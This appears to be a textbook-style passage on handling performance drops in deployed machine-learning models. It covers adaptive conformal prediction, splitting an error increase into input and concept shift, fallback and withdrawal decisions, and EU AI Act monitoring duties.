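When outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, operators can use them to correct the model's uncertainty estimates. *Conformal prediction* gives a range instead of a single answer. To predict delivery times with 90% coverage, a shop ranks the model's errors on 99 past deliveries by size, takes the 90th smallest, and sets the range to that many minutes on either side of each new prediction. The range contains the true time with at least 90% probability if the new delivery comes from the same distribution as the past ones.

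Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 for distributions that change. It widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t).$$

Here α is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the share of past errors that the current range leaves out, γ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 4.5 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.5.

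Suppose past errors were spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, and a storm then makes every prediction wrong by an hour. To keep the example simple, the shop doesn't add the new errors to its records:

| Delivery | $\alpha_t$ | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | ±18.0 minutes | Miss |
| 2 | 5.5% | ±18.9 minutes | Miss |
| 3 | 1.0% | ±19.8 minutes | Miss |
| 4 | −3.5% | No limits | Success |

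When $\alpha_t$ is below zero, the range has no limits, so it can't miss. The range stays unlimited until enough successes bring $\alpha_t$ back up, and then the method misses again. Over 20 deliveries in the storm, the method misses four times and gives a useless range the other 16 times.

The method still guarantees a long-run miss rate of 10%, because $\alpha_t$ can never go far below 0 or above 1. With these settings, the miss rate over *T* deliveries differs from 10% by at most 19/*T*, whatever the data. That bound is 1.9 percentage points over 1,000 deliveries, but over a week of 20 deliveries it is 95 points, which is too large to be useful.

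The average can also hide a group for which the ranges always fail. If 10% of deliveries go to islands, and the method misses all of those and no others, it still meets its target exactly. Late feedback also delays corrections. If the shop learns each outcome 50 deliveries late, it sends out 50 ranges during the storm before making its first correction.

### Dividing a drop between its causes

Once some outcomes are known, the developer can measure the model's error directly and look for the reason it has risen. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. They can compare that relation only for inputs that occur in both the old and the new data, so they construct a *shared distribution* that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

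$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where *p* is how common an input was in the old data and *q* is how common it is in the new. Suppose a bank's fraud model now meets these purchases:

| Purchase | Old share | New share | Shared distribution | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a shop | 60% | 30% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Online | 40% | 40% | 50% | 6% | 10% |
| Abroad | 0% | 30% | 0% | None recorded | 30% |

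The overall error has risen from 3.6% to 13.6%. The old error rates average 4% over the shared distribution, so 0.4 points of the increase come from harder but familiar purchases becoming relatively more common. The new error rates average 6% over the same distribution, so concept shift adds another 2 points. The remaining 7.6 points come mostly from purchases abroad, which the model never saw in training.

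Cai and colleagues train a classifier to estimate how likely each case is to be old or new, and use these probabilities to weight the cases, because real inputs don't fall neatly into three groups. The method needs enough new labels to measure error, usually far fewer than training a new model would take. The result depends somewhat on how they define the shared distribution, and the boundary between the two kinds of input change is partly arbitrary. For purchases abroad, nobody can tell whether the relation has changed, because there are no old cases to compare them with.

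Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by creating problems whose causes they knew. A model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a concept shift. The researchers had left out education, and education levels differ between the states. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any new training data from Maryland.

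Two other models trained on data with too many young people needed different remedies. The first model's data contained nobody over 25, and collecting data on all ages raised its accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. The second model's data included older people, but too few of them, and giving them more weight was enough to raise its accuracy from 69% to 80%.

### Retraining, falling back or withdrawing

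Retraining is the usual response to a drop in performance, but it works only if the new data contain correct answers. Suppose customers take up to two months to report a stolen card. If thieves change their methods today and the bank retrains next week, most of the new frauds will still be recorded as honest purchases, and the retrained model will learn to let them through. The bank would do better to leave out purchases too recent for a reliable label, but then the retrained model can't learn about the new fraud for two months.

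In the meantime the bank can switch to another method. Switching makes sense if that method's error is lower than the model's current error, even if the model did better when it was new. Suppose a simple set of rules is wrong on 8% of purchases of every kind. Using the rules for everything would cut the bank's error from 13.6% to 8%. Keeping the model for shop purchases, where it is still better, and using the rules for the rest would cut it to 6.2%. Google could similarly have switched to a simple forecast based on the CDC's older flu reports.

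A fallback needs enough capacity to handle many cases at once, which Waymo's remote staff lacked during the San Francisco power cut. Withdrawing the model makes sense when no fallback can cope, or when the model's output does more harm than no output. For example, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because there were too many of them.

Withdrawing the model can also do harm, because patients may lose warnings that would have helped them. Deciding in advance what level of error or workload would trigger withdrawal, and who can order it, saves time when something goes wrong and makes it harder for a company to explain away bad results.

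### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk uses include credit scoring that can deny people a loan and safety components of products, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

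These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
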